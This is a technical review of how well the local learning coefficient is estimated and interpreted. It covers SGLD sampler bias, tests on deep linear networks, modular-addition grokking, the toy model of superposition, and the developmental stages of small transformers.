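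Across ten training runs, the estimates varied little and were a tiny fraction of the number of parameters. These settings also limit the error from a nonzero gradient. When the spring dominates, that error is about (nβ)²/γ times the squared length of the gradient, which makes the multiplier roughly five here. The estimate may therefore be a reliable count of the steepest directions, but its stability across runs does not show that it is close to the model's λ. Lau and colleagues aimed only to test whether the estimator gave consistent results for a language model.

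A checkpoint's estimate can also change because its parameters change scale. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.25 to the estimate. If training rescales the network so that half the change in the parameter produces the same change in the outputs, the curvature quadruples. The estimated contribution then rises to 0.40, although the true contribution is ½ in both cases.

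Furman and Lau tested this kind of rescaling in small ReLU networks. They multiplied one layer's weights by a factor and divided the next layer's by the same factor, varying it over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same, but they had compensated for the rescaling by adjusting the sampler by hand, using the known factor. In ordinary training nobody knows the factor in advance, so a gradual change in the size of the weights could look like a change in λ.

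### Tests against known coefficients

The most demanding tests use deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient in 2024. Furman and Lau found that their estimates closely matched the exact values at up to 100 million parameters. They tested random networks in six size classes, the smallest with about a thousand parameters, and generated 54 networks in the largest class and 93 to 100 in each of the others. They used up to a million examples and 50,000 sampling steps, set γ = 1, and kept only the last tenth of each chain. Some chains failed to produce a usable result.

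Furman and Lau estimated λ at exact solutions and also after training each network for 50,000 steps with ordinary gradient descent. The agreement remained good after training. The results from trained networks are stronger evidence for the method because researchers normally have only trained parameters to work with. They also eased Lau and colleagues' concern about their using the same examples to find the minimum and to estimate λ.

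However, this test provides little evidence about networks that overfit. The examples contained no noise, and there were far more of them than the network had inputs, so a linear network that fits them exactly also has zero loss on fresh data. But for a network that has memorised part of an addition table, using the training sums or the whole table to compute the estimate determines whether a remaining slope causes an error.

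Furman and Lau also checked the sampler on a nonlinear network with two hidden layers of twenty ReLU neurons. The network's exact coefficient isn't known, so they compared SGLD with a slower method that uses every example at each step and corrects its numerical errors. The two agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This supports using small batches but doesn't test the formula that turns the average loss into λ, because both methods used it.

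Hitchcock and Hoogland improved the deep linear test by constructing solutions whose individual coefficients they could calculate. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all exact solutions, so it is only a lower bound for a randomly chosen one. Their "special" solutions have the smallest possible λ, while "generic" ones usually have less freedom and so a larger λ. They tested special solutions with up to 100 million parameters, but generic ones with only about 10,000, because the exact calculation quickly requires too much computation as models grow.

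All five samplers tested could produce estimates with an average error near zero at some step size, but plain SGLD did so only at step sizes where many of its chains diverged. Two methods that adapt the step for each parameter, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD and an Adam-like version, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also ranked solutions more reliably by their true coefficients. Reliable ranking matters for the marker claim, which depends on changes in the estimate rather than absolute values.

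The errors also depended on the type of solution. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated λ at special solutions but was accurate at generic ones, while the two adaptive methods overestimated λ at generic solutions. If a network moves from one type to the other during training, part of an apparent rise or fall in λ could therefore come from a change in the sampler's bias, even if every checkpoint were an exact minimum.

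Deep linear networks also lack some of the geometry found in other models. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that λ in a deep linear network always equals half the codimension of the set of exact solutions. The codimension is the number of independent directions leading away from that set. In the earlier example, u⁴ + v⁴, half the codimension is 1 but λ is ½. Tests on deep linear networks therefore cannot show how well a sampler handles minima of this kind in a large network.

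There is no general proof that SGLD works in these settings. Existing guarantees typically assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, but the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, and its gradient exceeds that limit when N is greater than 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe the good local estimates as an unexplained empirical result, so SGLD working in one architecture is weak evidence that it will work in another.

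None of these tests compared an estimate with a known coefficient at an unconverged checkpoint, where the ordinary loss has no local coefficient. Researchers could still test the sampler there by running a slower, more accurate method on the same distribution, as Furman and Lau did for the ReLU network at an exact solution.

Their experiment on linear networks during training comes closest. They trained networks with five inputs and five outputs from very small starting weights, so that they learned the components of the target one after another. For each estimate, they replaced the training targets with the checkpoint's own outputs, which made every checkpoint an exact minimum of the modified loss. The estimate rose each time the training loss fell and the network learned another component.

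The exact coefficient of the modified loss, however, does not change during this process. The five-by-five matrix that the network computes is almost certainly invertible from random initialization onward. If it is, adjusting the weights can produce any small change to its 25 entries, so the coefficient is 25/2, or 12.5, at every checkpoint. Early in training, some of these changes would require very large adjustments to the weights, so a sampler at finite temperature hardly detects them. The estimate rises as more components become large enough to detect, which makes it a useful marker of learning even though it differs from the exact coefficient.

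### Changing the sampler, the loss or the quantity

Adaptive samplers are the simplest remedy. They take larger steps in shallow directions and smaller steps in steep ones, so a single chain can explore both. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried them on individual attention heads in a four-layer transformer trained on ordinary text, where no exact coefficients exist. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD gave consistent curves over training, while plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the adaptive method failed visibly, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate numbers with no clear warning.

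Better sampling does not correct the error from a remaining slope. In the eleven-parameter example with no spring, an ideal sampler returns −9.5, and an adaptive sampler would probably reach that value sooner because it moves faster in the shallow direction. An adaptive sampler is still helpful for revealing errors that would not show up in a short chain.

A second remedy is to change the loss. Furman and Lau use the checkpoint's own outputs as targets. The direct counterpart for language models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of each sampled network. This divergence is smallest at the checkpoint, so every checkpoint is a minimum of the new loss. In the one-parameter valley, the slope term disappears and the estimate returns to ½ when the spring is weak.

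The ordinary coefficient measures how freely the parameters can vary without increasing the loss, while the divergence-based one measures how freely they can vary without changing the predictions. The two agree if the checkpoint already reproduces the true distribution, as in a perfect solution to modular addition. A language model never does, so the two can differ, because a change that improves its predictions lowers the loss but increases the divergence. The divergence-based coefficient may be more useful for the marker claim because it describes the current network rather than a better one nearby. But it does not directly support the preference claim, which concerns the loss.

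In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the volume of the neighbourhood around a checkpoint instead of the learning coefficient. They pick a random direction from the checkpoint and find how far the parameters can move before the divergence reaches a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats. They repeat this for many directions and combine the distances into a volume. They weight the volume by the distribution used to initialize the network, so the result is the probability that a random initialization would land in the neighbourhood.

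For the fully trained 31-million-parameter Pythia model, this probability was estimated at one in 10 to the power of 360 million. The method doesn't require a sampling chain to converge or the model to be at a minimum of the training loss, so it applies equally well at any stage of training. Across the model's checkpoints, the volume fell rapidly at first, then more slowly and smoothly.

The method also detected overfitting in an image classifier. Scherlis and Belrose trained one version partly to perform badly on a separate set of images, which made it generalize worse. It ended training with a smaller volume than the normal version, even when they measured both on held-out images. Its volume had been larger until around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation and separate sets also diverged sharply.

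The main difficulty is that a few very long directions can account for most of the volume. Suppose a neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with half its axes of length 1 and half of length 100. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, but the distance to the boundary in a random direction is typically only about 1.4. An estimate based on typical directions would be too small by a factor of about 10^850. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by favouring flatter directions, which they identify from statistics the optimiser already keeps. This raises the estimates considerably, but they say it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the true volumes.

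The method also has not found the low exponents that singular learning theory predicts. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff for Pythia, the volume scaled with an exponent of about d/2, the value for a regular model with d parameters. They suggest this is because they used the divergence instead of the loss, or because the initialization distribution limits how far flat directions can extend. The sampling method may also contribute. Along almost any fixed straight line, the divergence starts out quadratic, so the distance to the boundary grows as the square root of the cutoff. Combining such distances in d dimensions gives an exponent of d/2, even if the true exponent is much lower, unless the sample includes the rare directions that are almost flat.

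Volume at a fixed cutoff might still be a better measure than λ for the preference claim, because with finite data, a region's Bayesian weight also depends on its low-loss volume. But the cutoff would then have to apply to the loss, which brings back the problem of unconverged checkpoints. Scherlis and Belrose propose calculating volumes more accurately by running SGLD at a series of temperatures, which would provide a check on their faster method.

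## What many-epoch toy models have shown

Nearly all the many-epoch evidence about the LLC comes from two toy tasks, modular addition and the toy model of superposition. In modular addition, the estimated LLC falls as the network begins to generalise. In the toy model of superposition, a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers, the estimate rises each time the network improves. These results are compatible because the addition network has already fitted its training examples when its estimate falls, whereas the superposition network is still reducing its loss when its estimate rises.

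### How the estimate grows with the task

Participants in an October 2023 hackathon made early LLC estimates for modular addition. Their networks had one hidden layer and about 500 to 8,000 neurons. For each of five primes p, they trained five networks until the loss was close to zero and averaged the estimates. The averages grew almost exactly linearly with p and were about twice the theoretical value for the simplest such network that solves the task.

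Linear growth makes sense for a network that has learned the rule. Such networks arrange the numbers around circles and add by combining angles, so they must place p numbers correctly.

For comparison, the experimenters trained the same kind of network on random tables, in which a and b give the same answer in either order but the answers otherwise follow no rule. A network can only memorise such a table, and the estimate grew roughly as p². For tables up to p = 25, it nearly matched the number of memorised entries, apart from a constant offset. The fit was worse for larger tables, which the experimenters attributed to the networks being too small to memorise them well.

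The quadratic growth on random tables is more informative than the linear growth. These networks gain parameters in proportion to p, so any measure that tracked the parameter count would grow linearly, even on random tables. The contrast therefore supports the claim that the estimate distinguishes storing a table from using a rule. But it compares networks that learned different tasks rather than two solutions to the same task, and the two ranges of p that the experimenters trusted barely overlapped.

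Two details matter for language models. At the largest prime, the networks had learned between four and seven separate circles, yet their LLC estimates agreed to within about 10 per cent. Redundant copies of a mechanism seem not to affect the estimate, so a network could learn another copy without any visible change in the LLC. The estimates were also noisier when training ended further from zero loss, as it did for primes above 50.

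Cullen and colleagues derived exact coefficients for a simpler network, in which each hidden neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs. For K hidden neurons, their formula for a typical generalising solution is

λ = ½K(3p − 1)

In their experiments, the final estimate rose linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts. They kept the sampler's settings fixed and treated the estimates as meaningful only up to an unknown scale factor, so they tested the shape of the relationship, not its size. The network has 3pK parameters, so a simple parameter count would have passed the same test. At p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives a learning coefficient of 80,896, close to the 81,408 for a regular model with the same number of parameters.

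That value is too large for this task. The whole addition table has 53² sums with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 outputs in total. At a smooth solution, λ is half the number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter those outputs, so it cannot exceed about 74,400. If only the training sums are counted, the limit is about 29,800. Cullen and colleagues describe the formula as a reference value and warn that trained networks may have lower coefficients.

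The two sets of experiments also gave different results for width. At the hackathon, one network had more than three times as many parameters as another but only a slightly higher LLC estimate. Cullen and colleagues found that the estimate grew in proportion to width, even though networks of every width generalised. They concluded that the wider networks were not small solutions with spare neurons attached. The experiments used different architectures and sampler settings, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. Researchers need to explain it before they compare LLC estimates between language models of different sizes.

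### The fall at grokking

Cullen and colleagues measured the fall most thoroughly, using the same quadratic networks. They trained on 40 per cent of the table for p = 53, about 1,124 sums, for 100,000 epochs, and repeated this with 100 random seeds. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once. The estimated learning coefficient rose to a peak, then fell while accuracy on the withheld sums climbed. The pattern held for other primes, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights. Although the estimate used only the training sums, it reflected a change that training accuracy did not show.

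They also tracked the total curvature of the loss, summed over all directions. This simpler quantity peaked and fell with the LLC estimate during grokking, so up to that point the LLC estimate added little to an ordinary curvature measure. After the network had generalised, the LLC estimate kept falling to a plateau, while the total curvature rose.

With the sampler's settings (nβ = 30 and γ = 5), a direction counts substantially toward the learning-coefficient estimate only if its curvature is above about one sixth. The estimate fell while total curvature rose, which suggests that the curvature was concentrating in fewer, steeper directions. If weight decay had merely shrunk the weights and flattened the loss everywhere, both numbers would have fallen.

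The hackathon experimenters had already seen the estimate follow the loss on held-out sums, also at p = 53. They measured 25 checkpoints, spaced 60 batches of 64 examples apart, so the network saw each sum more than 30 times on average. That is far less repetition than 100,000 epochs, and the transition came early, so the pattern does not require an extremely long run.

Because most of these checkpoints were not at a minimum, the researchers restricted the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient at the checkpoint. In the earlier example of a network with ten settled directions and one falling direction, this change would remove the falling direction and give an estimate of 5.0 instead of −9.5, but it would also leave out that direction's contribution of ½. The method could be applied to a language model too, although an accurate gradient would require a lot of data, and directions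 in which the loss curves downward would still cause problems.

In a single run reported in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 40 per cent of the table for p = 53 and compared the LLC estimate with a count of the features the network was using. To count the features, they trained a second network to break the first one's activity into separate components, then measured how evenly the activity was spread among them. The feature count dropped sharply when the network generalised, around epoch 60. The LLC estimate rose at first and then declined smoothly for the rest of training, with no comparable drop then.

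The reported correlation of 0.91 between the two curves is weak evidence that the LLC marks the change, because any two quantities that mostly decline during a run will correlate strongly, and neighbouring checkpoints are not independent observations. Timing matters more for that claim, and in this run the LLC gave little indication of when the change happened.

Other measures also fall at grokking. *Less is More* (2025) tracked the local dimension of a small transformer's internal representations, roughly the number of directions in which they vary around a typical point. The dimension rose over the first few thousand steps, then dropped in the runs that grokked. In two runs trained on only 10 and 15 per cent of the data, the network did not generalise during the period studied, and the dimension stayed mostly flat after its initial rise.

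The LLC experiments lack a control like those two runs. To show that the fall in the LLC estimate marks generalisation, we need to know how the estimate changes over the same number of steps in a network that never generalises. Weight decay and continued training might lower it there too. The hackathon's random tables could have provided this control, but the experimenters reported only the values after training.

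### Whether the fall reveals a preference

Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high learning coefficient (λ) to a generalising solution with a lower one, but their formulas do not establish that the generalising solution's λ is lower. For a memorising network whose hidden weights stay frozen, they find λ between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. At p = 53 and K = 1,024, this range is about 2,800 to 27,100. The value for a typical generalising solution is 80,896, about three times the upper end.

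The two coefficients are not directly comparable, because freezing the hidden weights removes most of the parameters from the memorising network's coefficient. Cullen and colleagues also allow for a generalising solution that effectively uses fewer neurons, in which case the smaller number replaces K in the formula. Each neuron used adds 79 to the coefficient. The generalising solution would certainly have the lower λ if it used at most 35 of the 1,024 neurons, and certainly the higher one if it used 344 or more. They found that the final estimate grows in proportion to width, which makes a very small number of neurons less likely. The evidence for which solution has the lower λ therefore comes from the measured fall in the estimate, not from the formulas.

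A fall in the estimate also doesn't show why the network moved to the generalising solution. Larger learning rates shortened the delay before generalisation and lowered the peak of the estimate. This could be because noisier training avoids regions with a high coefficient or, more simply, because larger steps let the network reach the generalising solution sooner, before it has memorised as thoroughly.

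Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to connect the coefficient to the length of the delay between memorising and generalising. The hypothesis was based on the Arrhenius equation from chemistry, in which a reaction's speed depends exponentially on an energy. If training behaved similarly, the logarithm of the delay would change linearly with the difference in free energy between the memorising and generalising solutions.

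Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40 per cent of the table for p = 53. Only 168, about a third, grokked. Among these, the logarithm of the waiting time had a negative slope against the free-energy difference, but the difference explained little of the variation. Lakkapragada calls the slope consistent with the hypothesis. However, he defines the difference as the earlier free energy minus the later one and also states that it is negative, which would mean that grokking raised the free energy. Because the sign is unclear, the slope is weak support for a relationship in any particular direction.

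The analogy with chemical reactions gives little reason to expect a strong relation. A reaction's speed depends on the height of the barrier that the molecules must cross, not on the energy difference between start and finish. Lakkapragada proposes a way of estimating such barriers as the next step. The sample also leaves out networks that needed longer than the run to grok, so the longest waiting times are missing. The other 332 networks cannot serve as the missing control, because Lakkapragada calculated the LLC before and after the transition only for networks that grokked.

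A footnote in the same paper reports the reverse of the usual order on a sine-wave fitting task, though it gives no figures. A wide network meant to represent memorisation had a lower LLC than a compact model meant to represent generalisation, because the wide network had so many redundant parameters. A low LLC therefore cannot by itself identify the better solution when the architectures differ.

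Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, also use singular learning theory to explain modular addition, and report that λ collapses from about p²/2 to p/2, or from about 4,700 to 49 for p = 97. These values are half the number of nonzero weights in a separate model that the researchers designed to be easy to analyse, not measurements from a trained neural network. The collapse follows from an explicit penalty on nonzero weights in that model's objective. Zhang and colleagues say that the model illustrates a hypothesis about transformers but does not derive it from how transformers train.

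### Superposition: the estimate rises

The experiments by Chen and colleagues are closer to language modelling in an important respect, since the network cannot reach zero loss. Two numbers cannot represent six inputs perfectly, so even the hexagon leaves an error of 0.048. Each run used a fixed set of 1,000 examples for 4,500 or 5,000 epochs. However, each example is only a choice among six inputs and a value between 0 and 1, so 1,000 examples cover the possibilities well. The training and test losses fell together, which suggests that repetition played little part in the result.

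The researchers started one set of runs near an arrangement of four arrows, chosen so that the network would pass through several plateaus. They started a second set, of 400 runs, from samples of the Bayesian posterior for 100 examples. The runs paused at loss values that matched solutions the researchers had already classified. The LLC estimate rose in steps, jumping each time the loss dropped.

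Without further tuning, the estimator returned negative values on the highest plateaus. Chen and colleagues say the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly. This is useful evidence for the marker claim, since one can see each change in the arrangement of the arrows and compare it with the estimate. The absolute values on those plateaus cannot support the measurement claim.

The same experiments provide the clearest test of the preference claim, and training did not match the posterior. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior directly on ten datasets of each size and confirmed that it switches from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. The posterior therefore favours the hexagon at the 1,000 examples used for training, but the researchers never observed a training run move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely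 at any one step.

Some runs instead moved from the pentagon to a variant that, for the ignored input, always outputs its average value, 1/12. This lowers the loss to 0.0618. The variant has the same λ as the hexagon, 8.5, but a higher loss, so the hexagon should have about 900 times as much posterior weight at n = 1,000, counting only the loss and λ log n terms. The move to the variant also came earlier than the Bayesian account predicts. At n = 1,000, the variant's lower loss reduces the free energy by about 3.5 relative to the pentagon, but its higher coefficient raises it by about 10.4. The two effects balance only near n = 3,500. The smaller terms could shift these figures, but the general picture is that the network moved to a lower-loss solution it could reach, whether or not that lowered the free energy.

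Chen and colleagues hypothesize that a Bayesian phase transition underlies each abrupt change in training. This result is compatible with their hypothesis, because the Bayesian transition may occur at any sample size n, not just the size of the training set. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for all the transitions they saw except two, where it was inconclusive. But the hypothesis is easy to satisfy, because if a move lowers the loss and raises λ, the leading terms of the free energy must balance at some n. The experiments mainly tested whether λ rises when the loss drops, which could happen for many reasons. For example, a network that represents more features has more parameters to keep in place.

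Lakkapragada also tested the waiting-time hypothesis on 60 superposition models, each trained for 4,500 iterations. The fitted line sloped upward this time, but a simpler method of detecting transitions gave a downward slope, and Lakkapragada judged the experiment inconclusive. The choice of detection method would matter even more for a language model, whose loss curve is smoother.

In 2026, an experimenter trained 20 superposition models that differed only in random seed to see how often the textbook transition occurs. The experimenter tracked the effective rank of the weights, which measures how fully the network uses its two available dimensions. Only about a quarter of the runs showed the expected plateau followed by a jump in effective rank, from about 1.81 to 2.00. About one in five got stuck at a worse solution. In runs with a clean jump, the LLC estimate was higher at the jump than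 at randomly chosen points in the same run.

The experimenter then varied sparsity, the share of the time that each input is zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network kept two of its inputs and dropped the rest, so no superposition formed. If the estimate followed such transitions specifically, it should have drifted less than at the standard sparsity of 0.7, but it drifted about three times as much.

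The experimenter's conclusion that drift in the LLC does not track the formation of mechanisms is somewhat too strong. The network at 0.3 still had to learn two features. Each input is also active 70 per cent of the time instead of 30, which makes the loss roughly 2.3 times more sensitive to a change in how the network handles it. This greater curvature raises the LLC estimate at fixed sampler settings, which could explain part of the extra drift. Still, the result shows that a large change in the LLC can't be taken as evidence of a transition without looking inside the network. In the standard runs, features emerged around step 700, but the estimate changed measurably only with the later jump in rank.

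### What a single pass would leave out

These experiments often share three conditions: the network can lower its training loss by memorising, the loss can approach zero, and training continues long after the loss has stopped falling. A single-pass language model may meet none of these conditions. Some of the findings depend on them much more than others do.

| Finding | Claim | Needs a memorising solution? | Needs near-zero loss? | Needs long training at fixed loss? |
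|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate grows with p under a rule and with p² on random tables | Measurement | Only for the p² result | For accurate estimates | No |
| Estimate falls as the network groks | Marker | Yes | Yes, on the training data | Yes, though tens of epochs can be enough |
| Estimate keeps falling after generalisation | Marker | No | No, a flat loss would do | Yes |
| Estimate rises as the superposition loss drops | Marker | No | No | No |
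| Training fails to reach the solution that the posterior favours | Preference (against) | No | No | No |

The fall in the LLC at grokking is the finding least likely to carry over in its familiar form. Even in many-epoch training, it depends on how much of the table the network sees. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20 per cent of the table for p = 97, or 1,882 sums, because larger shares led networks in that set-up to generalise without the usual delay. Single-epoch training has no fixed training set to repeat. A network might still learn many separate answers first and replace them with a rule later, and its LLC might then rise and fall. But its loss would probably drop as the LLC fell, so the fall would no longer reveal a change that was not visible in the loss curve.

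The LLC's further decline after generalisation requires only that the network keep changing internally after it stops improving, whether or not it first learned a memorised solution. A whole language model rarely reaches that state in pretraining, but one of its mechanisms might if the model finished learning a narrow skill while its overall loss continued to fall. An LLC estimate for the whole model could hide that mechanism's decline.

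The rise in the learning coefficient in the superposition model is a better candidate for carrying over to single-epoch training. It occurred while the loss was falling toward a value above zero, with no sign of memorisation, so training on fresh examples would probably have produced much the same steps. The main obstacle is again size. The toy network has only 18 parameters, and training rearranges its six weight vectors one or two at a time, so its steps do not overlap as a language model's probably would.

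The superposition results suggest that in single-pass training, where the loss is usually falling, a rising LLC is the normal consequence of learning more. A researcher who knew only the grokking results might instead take a rise as a warning and a fall as a sign of generalisation.

The failure to reach the hexagon does not depend on repetition either, since thousands of passes gave the network far more time to reach this favoured solution than a single pass over the same examples would have. A larger network may have more routes between solutions, so it may not have the same barrier. Even so, none of these toy models provides a case, in repeated trials, where training reached one of two known solutions with equal loss rather than the other because its coefficient was lower.

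## What small transformers trained on little-repeated data have shown

Small transformers trained on fresh data help separate the effect of repetition from the effect of size. They are trained on each example about once, as language models are, but are small enough for researchers to work out what individual parts compute. Their LLC estimates mostly rise during training, as in the toy model of superposition. The estimates sometimes fall, but for different reasons than in grokking.

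The main experiments come from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, in which Jesse Hoogland and colleagues followed two models through training. The first is a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3.36 million parameters. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, with 100 new contexts of 1,024 tokens at each step. The run ended before using all the text set aside for it, so text could repeat only where the collection itself contained duplicates. The learning rate stayed at 0.001 throughout, so no decay had reduced the training noise before the last checkpoint.

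The second model has 51,717 parameters and performs linear regression. Each sequence contains up to eight pairs of an input x (four numbers) and an output y. Each y is a weighted sum of the four numbers plus noise. The model isn't given the weights and has to predict each y from the pairs before it. Each of the 500,000 training steps used 256 newly generated sequences, each with new weights, so nothing repeated. The learning rate rose until step 250,000 and then fell steadily until the end. This model therefore probably finished much closer to a minimum of its population loss than the language model did.

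### A language model in five stages

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout each run, smoothed the curve, and marked a boundary wherever it levelled off. They used plateaus because, in the Bayesian account, the posterior stays concentrated around one solution for a while before it moves to the next. They then looked for changes in the model that matched the stages. The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the plateau threshold, but once these are fixed, placing the boundaries requires no further human judgment.

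| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common runs of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Attention to the previous token |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

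The match is closest at the first boundary. Around step 900, the model's predictions came nearest to the frequencies of bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) in the training text. Until then, deleting the model's information about token positions barely changed its loss. Afterwards, the deletion raised the loss, and the model improved sharply on common longer sequences, such as the tokens that make up "Linux" or "database".

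The induction circuit formed over the next two stages, LM3 and LM4. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will follow again. For example, if the name "Dursley" is split into three tokens and has already appeared once, the head helps the model complete it the next time. Induction heads rely on first-layer heads that attend to the previous token. Two of these first-layer heads strengthened during LM3, and two induction heads formed during LM4. During LM4, the model also became much better at predicting tokens late in a context than early ones.

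These boundaries are hard to see in the language model's loss curve, so the match is useful evidence for the marker claim. The LLC estimate also doesn't simply rise in proportion to the fall in loss. The loss fell almost as much in LM5 as in LM4, but the estimate rose only about a fifth as much.

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five seeds, varying the initial weights and the order of the data. The first four stages appeared in all five runs, while LM5 split into two further stages in three of them. The stages are therefore not an accident of one run, but every run used the same architecture and the same reduced vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. The researchers suspect the small vocabulary made the first plateau more prominent, because individual bigrams are more frequent when there are fewer kinds of token.

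Results from a one-layer version of the model make the direction of the changes harder to interpret. Like the two-layer model, it learned bigrams by step 900 and then began to use position, but its LLC estimate dropped between steps 400 and 900, while the two-layer model's rose over its first 900 steps. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate the drop closely. The sampler settings differed between the two models, so part of the discrepancy may come from the measurement.

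The comparison also mostly starts from plateaus in the estimate and looks for changes in the model. A developer who wanted the LLC to warn of important changes would need to know how often they happen without a plateau. The heads of the induction circuit started to work together during LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs, and no stage boundary marked the change. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to show up as separate stages.

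### The timing does not fit a Bayesian transition

The stages resemble the Bayesian sequence, in which the loss falls and λ rises at each transition, but the timing of LM4 does not fit a literal Bayesian transition. The model at the end of LM4 has a loss 0.40 lower and an estimated coefficient 8.62 higher than the model at the start. If the two are treated as competing solutions, the leading terms of their free energies balance at about 100 tokens, but LM4 began after about 870 million tokens, and a single training step used 102,400.

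The estimate may be far below the true coefficient, since the sampler used a low inverse temperature (nβ about 22). But for accuracy and complexity to balance at 870 million tokens, λ would have to rise by about 17 million, and its largest possible value for a model of this size is half the number of parameters, or about 1.7 million. Counting contexts instead of tokens makes the required rise even larger. So if n is the amount of data the model has seen, this trade-off cannot explain why induction took so long to appear. A more likely reason is that gradient descent needed thousands of steps to build a circuit whose parts are of little use separately.

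Hoogland and colleagues use the Bayesian process as an analogy that suggests where to draw the boundaries between stages of training. They call their results suggestive evidence of a link between the geometry of the loss and the model's development, and leave it to future work to show that one causes the other.

### A regression model whose estimate falls

In the regression model the LLC estimate fell much further, although the model had no fixed training set to memorise.

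| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | It learned the best guess without context |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to infer the rule from the context |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It became worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same decline continued |
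| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

The model first learned to guess zero, which is the best guess without context because the hidden rules average to zero. It then learned to use the earlier pairs, which accounts for most of the improvement in loss and most of the rise in the estimate. During LR3 and LR4, the estimate fell by about a third of its earlier rise, while the loss kept improving slightly.

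Hoogland and colleagues propose a mechanism for part of this fall. The network's layer normalization steps rescale the internal signal and then multiply each of its 64 channels by a trained weight. In LR3 and LR4, many of these weights shrank to zero in the layer normalization step just before the output. When a channel's weight is zero, the parameters that read from that channel can vary much more without changing the predictions. The training used neither weight decay nor dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), so no explicit penalty drove the weights to zero.

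The free energy formula does not predict the network's move to a solution with more freedom at almost the same loss, though the move seems at first to support the preference claim. The later solution has both a lower loss and a lower coefficient, so its leading terms are smaller at every n, and a Bayesian learner should not have settled on the earlier solution at all. Hoogland and colleagues point this out and call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem. They add that their argument holds only if the weights reach exactly zero, and that other causes may contribute to the fall.

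The rising learning rate is one such possibility. It climbed from less than a fifth of its peak to about half during LR3, and peaked during LR4. Lau and colleagues found lower LLC estimates at higher learning rates in an image classifier, so larger steps may have pushed this network toward solutions with a lower LLC. Repeating the run with a constant learning rate would test this.

All five stages appeared in each of five training runs, with little variation. The last stage, LR5, still calls for caution because its total LLC change of 3.56 is smaller than the standard deviation of repeated LLC estimates with different random seeds, which averaged 4.2 over training. In LR4, the LLC fell by 44.1, far more than this standard deviation.

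For this model, Hoogland and colleagues also measured the total curvature of the loss and its largest curvature in any direction. These measures showed only one of the four boundaries. They started falling around step 20,000, while the LLC estimate was still rising, and started rising around step 120,000, while the estimate was still falling. Cullen and colleagues saw the same divergence in modular addition after grokking, so it does not depend on many-epoch training. The LLC estimate evidently contains information that these curvature measures do not.

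### Checkpoints that are not minima

Neither model was at a minimum of its population loss for most of training. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the conditions under which the LLC exists. They use the estimates anyway, partly because earlier experiments had obtained sensible estimates at such points, and partly because their own estimates were stable once the localization was strong enough. They speculate that the sampler may be measuring the coefficient of some other function that has a critical point at the current parameters, but nobody has identified such a function.

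A stable estimate is weak reassurance, because strong localization can hide the error caused by a remaining slope as well as remove it. For the regression model, we can still put a rough limit on this error, since the slope can lower the estimate by at most nβ times the amount the loss can still fall nearby. If later training shows that amount, it was 0.149 at step 40,000 and 0.029 at step 320,000. With nβ = 66.7, the estimates at those steps are too low by at most about 10 and 2. Correcting them would make the drop in the estimate between the two steps larger, so the slope probably did not cause that drop.

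The language model does much worse on the same check. At step 900 its loss still had to fall by 2.14, so at nβ = 21.7 the estimate could be off by up to 46, nearly as much as it rose over the first two stages combined. The strong localization (γ = 100) must have prevented most of this error, but nobody knows how much remains.

The meaning of the small dip in LM3 is especially uncertain. A drop of 1.57 would follow if the sampler could lower the loss nearby by just 0.07 more than before. That is plausible just before the induction circuit forms, when a new way to reduce the loss is becoming available. Hoogland and colleagues call the dip a simplification and suggest that it may reflect an interaction between heads. It could equally be a sign that the model is about to learn something. The dip appeared in all five runs, but this doesn't favor either explanation because both predict it.

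A smaller mismatch with the theory is that a language model's loss adds up predictions from overlapping parts of the same text, which are not independent. This mattered little in the regression model, where a version of the loss without the overlap ranked the checkpoints in the same order and gave a noticeably different value only for the final one.

### Following individual attention heads

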